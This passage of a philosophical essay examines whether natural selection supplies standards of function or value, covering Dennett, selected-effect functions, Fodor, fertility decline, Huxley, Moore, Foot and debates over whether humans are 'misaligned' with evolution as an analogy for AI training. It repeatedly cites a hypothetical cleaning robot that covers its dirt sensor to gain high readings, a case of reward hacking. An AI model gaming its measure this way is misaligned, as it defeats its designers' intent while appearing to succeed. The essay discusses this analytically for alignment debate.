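The philosopher Daniel Dennett nevertheless thought that we should treat selection as a designer. His example, from 1987, is an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. Some metal slugs also set it off, and we call those cases mistakes because the machine's builders and owners want it to detect quarters. The mechanism itself responds to these slugs exactly as it does to quarters, so nothing in it makes those cases mistakes.

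Now suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama. A standard vending machine can't distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984. If a local drinks company chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. If the machine arrived by accident and nobody has yet chosen it for anything, accepting its first coin is neither correct nor a mistake, even though its insides are the same in every case.

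Dennett thought the same was true of living things, with natural selection in the company's place. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it preserved hearts because they pump blood and not because they thump. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since it removes competitors for food, but the chick doesn't know it. The title of Dennett's *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* comes from a Victorian critic, who objected that on Darwin's theory someone could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought the critic had described the theory correctly and that the theory was true.

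One objection is that selection, unlike the drinks company, has purposes only in a metaphorical sense. Dennett answered with a story about a person who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry her capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so she designs it to make its own plans. Another robot might persuade it to abandon her. If we insist that the robot's purposes are second-hand because she built it to serve hers, Dennett argued, we should say the same of our own, since selection built us as survival machines for our genes.

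Before the robot existed, the sleeper already wanted to reach 2401, but genes have never wanted anything. Dennett agreed, calling genes only the beneficiaries of the design process and attributing the design to the process as a whole. In that case, nobody had a prior goal that humans could fail to serve.

Dennett also accepted that selection leaves no plans to consult. When the evidence supports two accounts of what an organ is for equally well, he thought there was no further fact about which is right. He was nearly as sceptical about human designers. If someone sets out to make a watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, Dennett doubted that asking the maker would settle what the object is. He may be right, but asking would still settle whether the maker got what he wanted, and the complaint about the cleaning robot requires only that.

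### What hearts are for

Other philosophers have tried to explain biological error without speaking of selection as if it had intentions. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed related accounts based on natural selection. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing E if selection preserved the trait because earlier instances of it did E. Philosophers call E the trait's selected-effect function.

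The definition allows for failure because it depends only on a trait's history. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan pointed out that most sperm never fertilise an egg, although fertilising one is their function. On this theory, a trait can fall short of a standard that nobody set. But Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, has argued that functions need a designer.

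The theory has the strange consequence that a working organ has no function if it has no ancestors. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on writing philosophy. Davidson used the story to discuss thought and meaning, but it is also used as a standard objection to the selected-effect theory of function. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but it descends from no earlier hearts. According to the theory, it therefore has no function, and a failed valve would not be a malfunction, though a cardiologist would presumably call it one.

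Millikan and Neander accept the consequence. They want to explain what functions are in actual biology, and they don't think a chance duplicate refutes their account, any more than an imaginary liquid that looked like water would refute the claim that water is H₂O.

Another possible reply draws on the cleaning robot. If lightning assembled a copy of the robot and the copy covered its sensor, it would defeat nobody's intention, and it would be odd to call this reward hacking. Any standard outside a thing can be absent while the thing itself stays the same, so Swampman poses no special problem for the appeal to selection. But he does show how far outside a person this standard would lie. Swampman cares about Davidson's friends exactly as Davidson did, yet if evolutionary history supplied the standard for caring, only Davidson's affection could meet it or fall short.

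### Frogs, flies and pellets

A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. It will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. That snap is a mistake if selection preserved the tongue flick for catching flies, but not if selection preserved it for catching small dark things.

Jerry Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* (2008) that nothing about selection could decide whether frogs were selected for catching flies or for catching small dark things. In a pond where all the small dark things are flies, selecting frogs that catch one also selects frogs that catch the other, but selecting *for* one is not the same as selecting *for* the other. Fodor illustrated the difference with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell, and whose best-selling plants happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots, because she would breed plants with short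 roots if customers began to prefer them.

Saying that frogs were selected for catching flies therefore involves a claim about what would have happened if most of the small dark things had been pellets. Fodor thought such a claim could be true only if there were a selector with something in mind, like the grandmother, or a general law about which traits win. He rejected the first because "natural selection doesn't have a mind", and compared Mother Nature with an imaginary Granny Gravity whose preferences would explain why things fall. He doubted that any such laws exist, because a trait's value depends so heavily on the animal's surroundings and its other traits. Being big, for example, helps some creatures and harms others. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain the distribution of traits in living populations.

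That conclusion is much too strong, as an example Fodor discusses suggests. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had described a device that sorts pebbles through round holes. If all the round pebbles happen to be red, only red pebbles get through, but the device sorts by shape, because a round green pebble would also get through. Fodor replied that this is true because of the device's structure, not a law of selection, and that pebbles don't compete as organisms do. But if a device's structure can settle what it sorts for without a mind or a general law, it is hard to see why a pond's structure couldn't settle what frogs are selected for.

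In a later exchange with Fodor and his co-author Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Sober observed that the distinction may look like the ordinary one between causes and correlations. Pumping blood helped animals survive, and thumping merely accompanied it. Several critics thought that if Fodor's argument worked, scientists could not separate causes from correlations in any field. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied this and said that selection-for raises a special problem.

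A causal test rules out thumping as the heart's function, but it doesn't settle what the frog's response was selected for. A dark speck triggers the tongue, the tongue brings in a fly, the fly nourishes the frog, and the nourishment helps the frog breed. Each step helped cause the next, so none is a mere side effect. Millikan emphasises the step that benefits the frog, so on her account the function is catching food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Neander emphasises what the frog's visual system can detect, so on her account the system responds correctly to a pellet. They could agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors.

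A sweet tooth raises the same difficulty. If selection preserved it for leading people to sweet things, it succeeds when someone drinks diet cola, but if selection preserved it for leading people to calories, it fails. If its function is to help people reproduce, it may also fail when a celibate person eats a ripe pear.

Selection therefore settles what some traits, such as hearts, are for. Although this standard is incomplete, we can use it to identify failures in the cases it covers, as we did with the designer's incomplete intentions. But a designer who had never thought about pellets could usually tell us whether she wanted the robot to collect them, whereas even if we knew every detail of the history of selection, we would still have to choose which step in it to call the purpose.

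Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agency. They sometimes treat an organism as an agent trying to leave descendants, and sometimes treat selection itself as an agent choosing among designs. Okasha argues that it can make sense to treat an organism as an agent if its traits all work towards one overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose. A mouse whose genes sabotage one another's sperm has less of this unity than most organisms. He is more doubtful about treating selection as an agent, partly because it does not reliably maximise any one quantity. An organism could therefore have goals even if the process that produced it has none.

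### Measure or target?

A similar dispute concerns whether inclusive fitness is evolution's objective, as people assume when they compare evolution to AI training. In a 2023 forum post, Kaj Sotala argued that it isn't, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't the thing selection favours.

Sotala imagined breeding moths for light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene for light wings, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. He breeds the ones that look light enough to him, which are all of the 36, three-quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. If each chosen moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, a light copy leaves 45 descendants on average and a dark copy leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions. But he was breeding for lightness, and it would be strange to say he was breeding for fitness, since any trait he favoured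 would have come out fittest. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing, by eating some moths and missing others.

On this view, what selection favours keeps changing. Light peppered moths were common in England until industrial soot made dark ones harder for birds to see, and the light ones became common again when the air cleared. In some bacteria, selection favours different strains in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and takes over. The toxin is then useless because every survivor is immune, so strains that stop making it save energy and spread. Once the toxin is gone, the antidote is useless too and disappears, which leaves the population vulnerable to the toxin again.

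Philosophers of biology have a similar disagreement. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* contrasts definitions that require differences in fitness with definitions that require a trait to have a certain causal role.

Several readers disagreed with Sotala. One suggested that animals in a changing climate have always been selected for a single conditional trait, growing long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm. With enough such conditions, the list of traits amounts to fitness. Another thought fitness was better for making predictions. We can't predict which moth will do well on a green wall from a list of the colours that spread in the past, but we might by asking which moth will leave more offspring.

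Another reader compared the situation to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its training favoured different tactics as its opponents improved, but always rewarded winning. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then losing, then winning again.

Sotala's moth example counts against his own proposal as well as the one he was attacking. Lightness was the target because he wanted light moths. When birds do the selecting instead, the arithmetic is the same but nobody wants anything, so there is no more reason to call lightness the aim than fitness. He and his critics are describing the same births and deaths at different levels of detail, and both descriptions are useful, but neither gives selection an aim.

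### Two kinds of misalignment

In another 2023 forum discussion, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell and someone writing as TechneMarke ended with a distinction that makes the disagreement easier to state. TechneMarke began by arguing that humans are misaligned with evolution because most people plainly don't spread their genes as widely as they could. Cannell replied that the enormous human population shows the opposite.

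TechneMarke came to reject an assumption behind both positions, that evolution has a utility function. As TechneMarke used the term, a utility function ranks long-run futures and belongs to something that can plan for them, and evolution doesn't plan. TechneMarke compared evolution to a computer program that searches for fast chip layouts. The program may find extremely good layouts, but it has no preferences about the rest of the world.

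Cannell thought this was too narrow. He argued that evolution changes populations in a consistent direction, and that this direction is its utility function. He proposed a test of whether the direction is real, using a hypothetical model that can predict the fitness of any set of genes. With this model, we could store the DNA of everything that has ever lived in far less space than random sequences would need, because selection has left a pattern in it.

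The pattern is real, and TechneMarke agreed that evolution optimises in this broad sense, but such a pattern doesn't require a goal. Rivers aren't trying to reach the sea, yet someone with a map of the hills and a knowledge of gravity could describe the course of every river very compactly.

TechneMarke therefore distinguished two kinds of misalignment. An agent is selection-misaligned if a powerful process selected for X and produced an agent that strategically pursues something else. An agent is values-misaligned if another agent made it and it pursues a goal that tramples its maker's goals. TechneMarke concluded that humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage, but can't be values-misaligned with it because evolution isn't an agent and has no goals.

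The definition of selection-misalignment depends on what X is, so it has the same problem as the frog example. If X is inclusive fitness, most people are selection-misaligned, since few organise their lives around it. If X is a set of traits such as affection for one's children and a liking for sweet food, most people pursue much of what selection favoured. Sotala holds roughly this second view, which explains how he and TechneMarke could agree about human motives and still disagree about whether humans have departed from anything.

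A machine can also have one kind of misalignment without the other. A robot that covers its dirt sensor because it seeks high readings is values-misaligned, since its designer wanted a clean floor, but it is not selection-misaligned, since it is pursuing what its training selected for. The robot that learned to seek out white floors is misaligned in both ways, at least once it reaches a building where the clean floors are brown. A couple who use contraception may be selection-misaligned, depending on what we put for X, but they can't be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no goals.

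## Do people depart from what they were selected for, and is that a mistake?

If we take inclusive fitness as what humans were selected for, we can test whether they depart from it, because biologists can estimate fitness. We can then ask whether people leave fewer descendants than they could and, if so, whether that is a mistake.

### Kestrels and Swedes

Between the later nineteenth century and about 1970, the number of children a typical mother had in most of Europe fell from more than five to fewer than three, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. Other parts of the world followed. The United Nations put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from about five in the early 1960s. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces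 itself. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75.

Births fell as people grew richer, although animals generally breed more when food is plentiful. But a small family isn't always bad for fitness. In the 1940s, the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay only as many eggs as they can find food for. Biologists have since tested the idea by moving newly hatched chicks from one nest to another. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe kestrels that received extra chicks and raised more young that season, but were less likely to survive and breed again, so they did worse over their lifetimes. Some researchers suggested that modern parents limit their families for a similar reason, since two rich, well-educated children might eventually produce more descendants than six poor ones.

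*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this suggestion on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The study used Swedish registers to trace their descendants to the end of 2009. The people born at the hospital had 1.7 children on average, and their parents had 3.2.

People from families of one or two children had better school marks than people from families of seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation, and they went to university more often and earned more. These advantages were greatest in families that were already well off, and Goodman and colleagues could still detect most of them two generations later. However, coming from a small family did not make those later generations more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and it did not lead them to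 have more children.

To estimate a person's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect by that descendant's relatedness to the person (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild), then added the results. For example, a woman with a retired son who expects no more children and three young granddaughters who can each expect 1.2 children would score 3 × 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.9.

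This score rose with the number of children in a nearly straight line all the way to the largest families, whether the person's parents had a high or a low social position. If limiting births increased fitness in the long run, the score would have levelled off or fallen beyond some moderate family size. The best number of children for fitness was therefore far above 1.7.

Uppsala is only one place, with an unusually generous welfare state, and people who have many children may differ from others in ways that registers don't record. Richer parents can often afford both more children and more for each child, which can hide the disadvantages of an extra one. Goodman and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for the family's social position, but they could not run an experiment as the kestrel researchers did.

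They also counted only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness also includes the effect of helping relatives reproduce. Counting that help probably wouldn't make small families fitness-maximizing. A niece is half as closely related as a child, so a childless aunt's help would have to lead to two extra nieces or nephews for each child she could have had. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that modern low fertility is "unlikely to be fitness-maximizing", although Lawson also worked on the Uppsala study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

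One explanation, proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children, and that they still strive for them now that nearly every child survives. In many pre-industrial societies, richer men did have more children. That link has since weakened and in some places reversed. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, found that women of higher social position had fewer children.

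Other researchers emphasise contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, or the spread of ideas about family size. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) compares several such hypotheses. Stockholm University's *The demographic transition* describes a mathematical model in which cultural evolution can cause fertility to decline but biological evolution cannot.

Only some of these explanations imply that anyone has made a mistake. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that parents overestimate how much another child would disadvantage the children they already have. A couple who stop at two for that reason may be wrong about something that matters to them. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also think people may have fewer children mainly to advance their own careers, which would help explain why many have none. A woman who prefers her work to a third child needn't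 be wrong about anything, even if her fitness is the same as the misinformed couple's.

### When the environment changes

Biologists often describe junk food and contraception as cases of evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines a mismatch as harm done in a new environment by a trait that evolved in an old one. To demonstrate a mismatch, a researcher has to identify the trait and both environments, then show that the trait does worse in the new one. To make a strong case, the researcher also has to specify which population evolved, how the trait passes from parents to offspring, and what selection favoured in each environment.

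Researchers have met this standard for some aquatic insects. These insects find ponds by the polarised light that water reflects. Solar panels reflect it too, and the insects prefer the panels to water and lay their eggs on them, where the eggs die. Horváth and colleagues confirmed the cause by measuring the light and letting insects choose between surfaces. When they added white borders that don't polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

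Contraception is a harder case because the trait might be sexual desire, the pursuit of status or both, and the old environment has mostly disappeared. Some indirect evidence comes from Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, who looked at societies where birth and death rates are high, as they probably were for most of human history. In nearly every study, people who had more births also had more surviving children, even though a larger share of their children died. A strong sex drive therefore probably raised fitness when couples had no reliable way to prevent pregnancy, and it now does so much less.

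But even a well-documented mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. Lloyd and colleagues explain that "detrimental" usually refers to fitness but can also refer to welfare. A mismatch can therefore harm one without much affecting the other. For example, they would count a disease that strikes late in life as a mismatch even if it had almost no effect on fitness, because curing it would reduce suffering.

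| | Lowers her fitness | Defeats what she cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal diabetes at 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Heart disease at 80 | Hardly | Yes |
| Choosing to have one child | Yes | No |

The last row assumes that she could have raised more children and is happy with her choice. Someone who moves from the first row to the third and calls contraception a mismatch "just like" diabetes has changed the standard.

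A trait can also be mismatched if it never had a function. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, and many die when people introduce predators. Losing that fear may have been useful because it left more time for feeding, or mutations that weakened fear may have built up where fear made no difference. Lloyd and colleagues would call it a mismatch in both cases.

### Blank answers on a high-scoring exam

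Much of the recent argument about whether humans depart from what they were selected for began with a comparison between evolution and AI training. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison in 2022 to warn about AI. He wrote that when people become clever enough to work out how to have more descendants, "they invent condoms" instead. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, made the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

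Soares also suggested a test of whether someone values fitness. Suppose an engineer offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that calculates where food and shelter are likely to be. The enjoyment helped your ancestors find these things, but the device does it better, and the engineer will make sure that you don't become less attractive to potential partners. Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would accept, but most people would refuse.

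People often turn down ordinary chances to reproduce. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TechneMarke pointed out that few men are keen to donate sperm, and that many couples who could raise a child deliberately avoid conceiving one. Cannell answered that some men go to great lengths to father children by donation, and that a few have committed serious crimes to do so. TechneMarke agreed that such people come close to pursuing fitness but thought they were very rare.

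Cannell's main argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) was that if evolution was selecting for copies of genes, humans are one of its greatest successes. Cannell assigned a score of 1 to what we would expect of a typical great ape species and said that humans score more than 10,000. The figure is plausible if we count individuals, since there are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees. Cannell argued that, by this measure, what people think about when they reproduce hardly matters.

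He added that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because no other species on Earth may ever have become intelligent enough to build a civilisation.

The number of humans and the number of chances to reproduce that they decline measure different things. Suppose a student scores 80 on an exam where the average is 8, but leaves blank several questions she could easily have answered. Her score is excellent, but the blanks suggest that she wasn't trying to get the highest mark she could. She may have stopped early to meet a friend. Cannell compares the human population with those of other species, while Soares and TechneMarke look at the chances people decline.

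Cannell objected that individual failures are normal, since in many species only a small fraction of animals ever reproduce. That is true, but a male elephant seal that never mates has usually tried and lost. TechneMarke claimed that many people would obviously have had more children if they had tried to, and pointing to animals that tried and failed doesn't answer that claim.

The history of birth rates helps explain how both sides can be right. In the demographic transition, deaths fall first and births fall later. During the gap, parents have nearly as many children as before and far more of them survive, so the population grows rapidly. Much of the growth that Cannell cites came from this stage, and much of the other side's evidence comes from the next, when births fall. TechneMarke made the related point that people invented better farming and medicine for their own reasons, and one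 result was many more copies of human DNA. We can't infer from this what people will do once they can get what they want without having more children.

Some of Cannell's readers expected the decline to correct itself, because groups that have few children will shrink and people who want large families will become more common. Selection does have genetic variation to act on. In a 2023 study of 785,604 people of European ancestry, Mathieson and colleagues found 43 regions of DNA associated with how many children people had or whether they had any. Another reader replied that culture changes much faster than genes, and that few communities can keep outside influences away for long. Either forecast could be right. But even if everyone in the year 3000 longs for ten children, that won't show that a contented childless couple today have made a mistake, just as a future preference for opera wouldn't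 show that we are wrong to prefer jazz.

Soares's argument depends only on the factual claim that people pursue things other than fitness, and the evidence for that is strong. He doesn't claim that they are mistaken to do so. He has written that even if evolution could shout that it really wanted us to stick to our genes, we wouldn't particularly care, and he thinks evolution is too incoherent for us to read it as shouting anything.

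### Fittest to survive

The cleaning robot's designer could complain about the covered sensor because her own attempt had failed. When a couple use contraception, it is hard to find anyone whose attempt has failed, because the couple weren't trying to maximise fitness and selection doesn't try to do anything.

One reply is that a standard can apply even if nobody was attempting anything, as when a diseased heart malfunctions. But a malfunction doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. For example, a man who has a vasectomy wants part of his body to stop doing what it was selected to do, and he considers the operation successful if it stops.

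Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that conduct evolves as bodies do, and that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct. By this he meant conduct that makes life longer and fuller for the person, their children and their fellow human beings. He was not recommending the largest possible families, and he expected birth rates to fall as humanity developed.

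The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had defended Darwin's theory in public for decades, but he denied that it could guide how people should live. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He said that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the "fittest" plants, meaning only those that could live there, might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

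Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. Evolution might explain how we came to have both without giving us any reason to prefer one. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the evolutionary process that produced it, much as a gardener keeps out weeds that would otherwise take over.

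John Dewey, an American philosopher, replied in 1898 that the gardener is part of nature too. Her skills and her liking for flowers have natural origins, so the conflict is between one part of nature and another. This is a fair criticism of Huxley's picture of humanity at war with the cosmos, but it doesn't help Spencer. If the gardener and the weeds are both natural, we can't use naturalness to decide which should win.

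G. E. Moore made the logical objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Even if we establish that some form of conduct is more evolved, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore called the attempt to define "good" in such terms the naturalistic fallacy.

The argument shows less than Moore hoped. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. A Spencerian could likewise say that goodness turns out to be evolvedness. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because this explains why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt. The Spencerian would need a comparable reason to identify the good with the evolved, and Huxley's thief and lichens are reasons against it.

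Moore also noticed that Spencer may not have been defining "good" at all. In places, Spencer says that conduct is good if it brings more pleasure than pain, and he may have meant only that evolution tends to produce such conduct. Pleasure would then be the standard, and evolution would be evidence about what meets it. That position is much easier to defend, but it means that evolution doesn't determine what is good.

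More recent writers have often taken Huxley's side while drawing on newer biology. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich took up the idea that people are robots built by their genes, which Dennett had illustrated with the sleeper's survival machine. Genes that control a creature only through fixed reflexes keep it on a short leash. The leash is longer if the creature has general goals and can plan, and it may then find that its own goals conflict with the replication of its genes. Stanovich urged people to notice these conflicts and put their own goals first. He argued that they have no reason to follow a quick, automatic response that would spread their genes at the expense of what they want from life.

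"Rebellion" is too strong a word, because a rebel disobeys somebody and genes don't give orders. Selection also helped shape the goals for which a person would rebel. Stanovich answered this problem with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, and who can replace any plank but only while standing on others. In the same way, a person can criticise some of her goals in the light of the rest, and she then judges them by her own values rather than by fitness.

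In a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explained why fitness is absent from those values. Evolution could not produce apes that understood genetics and planned accordingly, so it produced apes with many separate desires, for food, sex, status, play and their children's company, because each had helped their ancestors to reproduce. The simulated birds that did better with a taste for novelty are a small example. The title refers to a science-fiction novel in which a dying god leaves fragments of itself in a human mind. On Yudkowsky's account, people's desires are such fragments, and learning how they evolved gives nobody a reason to replace them with the single goal of fitness.

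### Sugar and mirages

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) gives evolution a larger role. It proposes defining "human values" as whatever preferences about outcomes humans evolved to have as social animals. Future AI systems could use this definition when they try to learn what people want. Evolutionary psychology, the field that explains behaviour by natural selection, would then be the science of human values.

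The proposal is attractive because it lets researchers investigate human values without first settling disputes that have divided philosophers for millennia. It also doesn't require those values to be complete or tidy. Dearnaley thinks that our evolved moral intuitions rank some outcomes clearly, such as human survival above extinction, and leave many others unranked. A designer's intention can also leave outcomes unranked.

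Above all, he wants a "theory of errors" that predicts when people will go wrong. An evolved response is most likely to misfire in conditions unlike those it evolved in. The theory does help find mistakes. Once researchers knew that insects were following polarised light, they knew to put white borders on the panels. Similarly, a man who learns that his appetite evolved when sugar was scarce has reason not to trust it in a supermarket.

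But the theory may count too many evolved responses as errors. One commenter objected that evolved loyalties favour "my tribe", and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answers in the essay that evolved fairness covers every member of one's society, and that a society which trades across the globe includes everybody. Yet a society of eight billion strangers is as far from ancestral conditions as a supermarket is. If unfamiliar conditions make an evolved response suspect, then concern for a stranger on another continent and the taste for sugar are both suspect. Most people would call the concern an improvement and the taste a weakness, so they need some other standard to tell them apart.

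Dearnaley tries not to claim any moral authority for evolution. He says that by "should" he usually means that humans tend to judge in a certain way, or that a strategy would increase fitness. When he recommends avoiding a maladaptive form of behaviour, he calls this "prudential advice", meaning advice about how to get what is good for oneself.

His example is that eating too much sugar and dying of diabetes is maladaptive, and "thus also clearly a bad idea". The conclusion is true, but the inference is doubtful. Having one child when you could raise six is also maladaptive, but few people would conclude that it is clearly a bad idea. Heart disease at 80 is hardly maladaptive, but it is still bad for the person who has it. Dying of diabetes is bad because people want to be healthy and alive, and they would want this even if diabetes didn't affect their reproductive fitness.

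So the advice has to serve a goal the listener already has. If that goal is her health, the advice is sound, but her reason to follow it is her wish to be healthy, not fitness. If the goal is fitness itself, most people have no reason to follow the advice unless fitness has authority over them, which Dearnaley says he isn't claiming. Moore raised the same choice for Spencer when he asked whether evolution was the standard or only evidence of what is pleasant.

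The choice matters most for Dearnaley's main recommendation, that people should not give moral weight to AI systems. He argues that moral feelings evolved to help us cooperate with other evolved creatures, so extending them to something we built is a maladaptive category error, like trying to drink from a mirage, and that it could lead to human extinction.

The danger of extinction would be an excellent reason, if he is right about it, because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. The comparison with a mirage is much weaker. A thirsty traveller who walks towards a mirage wants water and doesn't get it, so she fails by her own standard. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped people's own genes to spread, which it doesn't do when a couple adopt a child unrelated to either of them. But the couple wanted a child to love and they have one, so they haven't failed by their own standard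 or mistaken one thing for another.

Concern for an AI system might still be mistaken. If the system can't suffer, someone who pities it because they believe it can is making a mistake by their own standards, like the traveller. But Dearnaley sets the question of suffering aside, on the grounds that only an agent's responses make a difference to evolution. This explains what affected the spread of moral feelings, but not what a person who has those feelings should care about.

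Dearnaley nearly concedes the point when he imagines AI systems asking what to do about a love of sugar and fat that is killing people. They could respect the desires people have, or serve the desires people would have if they had evolved to fit the modern world perfectly. He says that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". He thinks the systems should ask what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He would add "and also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

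Most people have some reason to care about the earlier items on that list, because they would like to know more and to live up to their own hopes. Being more evolved is different. A woman perfectly adapted to a world with reliable contraception might find using it repulsive, but an actual woman who uses it can accept this and still not see it as a reason against her choice.

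## Can there be a standard for human values that nobody intended?

Fitness is a poor standard for human values because most people have no reason to care how they score on it. But a diseased heart has failed even though nobody gave it a task, so the lack of a designer doesn't rule out every standard. Some philosophers have looked for a standard for human values in the way human beings live, and others in the problem that ethics first helped people solve. Moral realists think there are truths about what is worth caring about that would hold even if everyone rejected them.

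### A wolf that stays behind

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we judge a person's will the way we judge an oak's roots. An oak with weak roots is defective because oaks need strong ones to stay upright, whatever anyone wants from the tree. She thought a person who doesn't care about keeping promises is defective in the same sense.

Foot built on work by the American philosopher Michael Thompson on sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs". Thompson thought that such sentences describe a form of life, and they can be true even if some or most individuals don't fit them. A lone wolf doesn't make the sentence about wolves false, and "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true although most mayflies die before they can breed. Thompson also thought that we depend on such sentences even to say what a living thing is doing. An amoeba dividing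 in two may look much like a cell dividing in a child's arm under a microscope, but the first is reproduction and the second is growth, only because amoebas and humans live in different ways.

Foot took four steps to get from these descriptions to the judgment that an animal is defective. Wolves have to stay alive and reproduce. They do this partly by hunting together. A wolf therefore ought to join the hunt, in the same sense that an owl ought to see in the dark. So a wolf that eats the kill but stays behind during the hunt has something wrong with it, as a lame wolf does. Not every true description leads to a norm. Blue tits have a blue patch on their heads, but if the patch plays no part in their lives, a blue tit without one isn't defective.

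People can't live well alone, and promises let them rely on one another without force. Foot retold a story about the nineteenth-century explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. He once found the man asleep and badly wanted a picture, but kept his word even though the servant would never have known. Promises would be much less useful if people kept them only when someone might find out they had broken them. Foot's account therefore implies that taking the photograph would have shown a defect of will.

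Foot's one change in moving from wolves to people was to deny that a good human life consists of survival and reproduction. Someone who can't have children lacks a capacity that humans normally have, but someone who chooses not to have any, perhaps for the sake of her work, need not have chosen badly. Her view is more plausible than using fitness as the standard. However, survival and reproduction made the standard for wolves definite, and Foot had to replace them with something vaguer.

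### What a zoologist would record

Several critics have argued that biology doesn't supply the norms Foot needs. In *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), William FitzPatrick argued that the traits of living things ultimately serve the spread of genes, which can conflict with a creature's own good. Joseph Millum argued in 2006 that Foot's judgements about living things require an evolutionary account of function, and that evolution is unlikely to have adapted people to be as virtuous as possible. Jay Odenbaugh (2017) tried selected-effect functions based on genes and then on culture, and concluded that both would lead to implausible moral judgements.

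For example, a male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs his predecessor fathered, which makes their mothers ready to mate again sooner. By Foot's four steps, a male that spared the cubs would be defective. Human beings may have comparable tendencies, such as hostility to outsiders. Someone studying bluegill sunfish would even have to record cheating as a normal way of life, alongside parental care. Some males build nests and guard the eggs, while others grow up small, slip into the nests and fertilise eggs that they leave the nest builders to look after.

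Foot and Thompson can reply that they never meant evolutionary functions. Foot warned readers not to confuse her use of "function" with the biologist's. She meant the part a trait plays in the life of the creatures that now have it, which is separate from how the trait spread. This reply is fair, and it means Foot does not have to choose a single purpose for each trait from its evolutionary history. But she still has to choose which parts of human life set the norms, because a zoologist would record that humans lie and go to war as well as that they keep promises and nurse the sick.

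John McDowell raised a different problem in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagined a wolf that acquires reason and can step back from its urge to join the hunt and ask why it should. Telling it that wolves need to hunt together doesn't answer the question, because the wolf may have noticed that it can eat well without helping. It can accept everything Thompson claims about wolves and still see no reason to join in.

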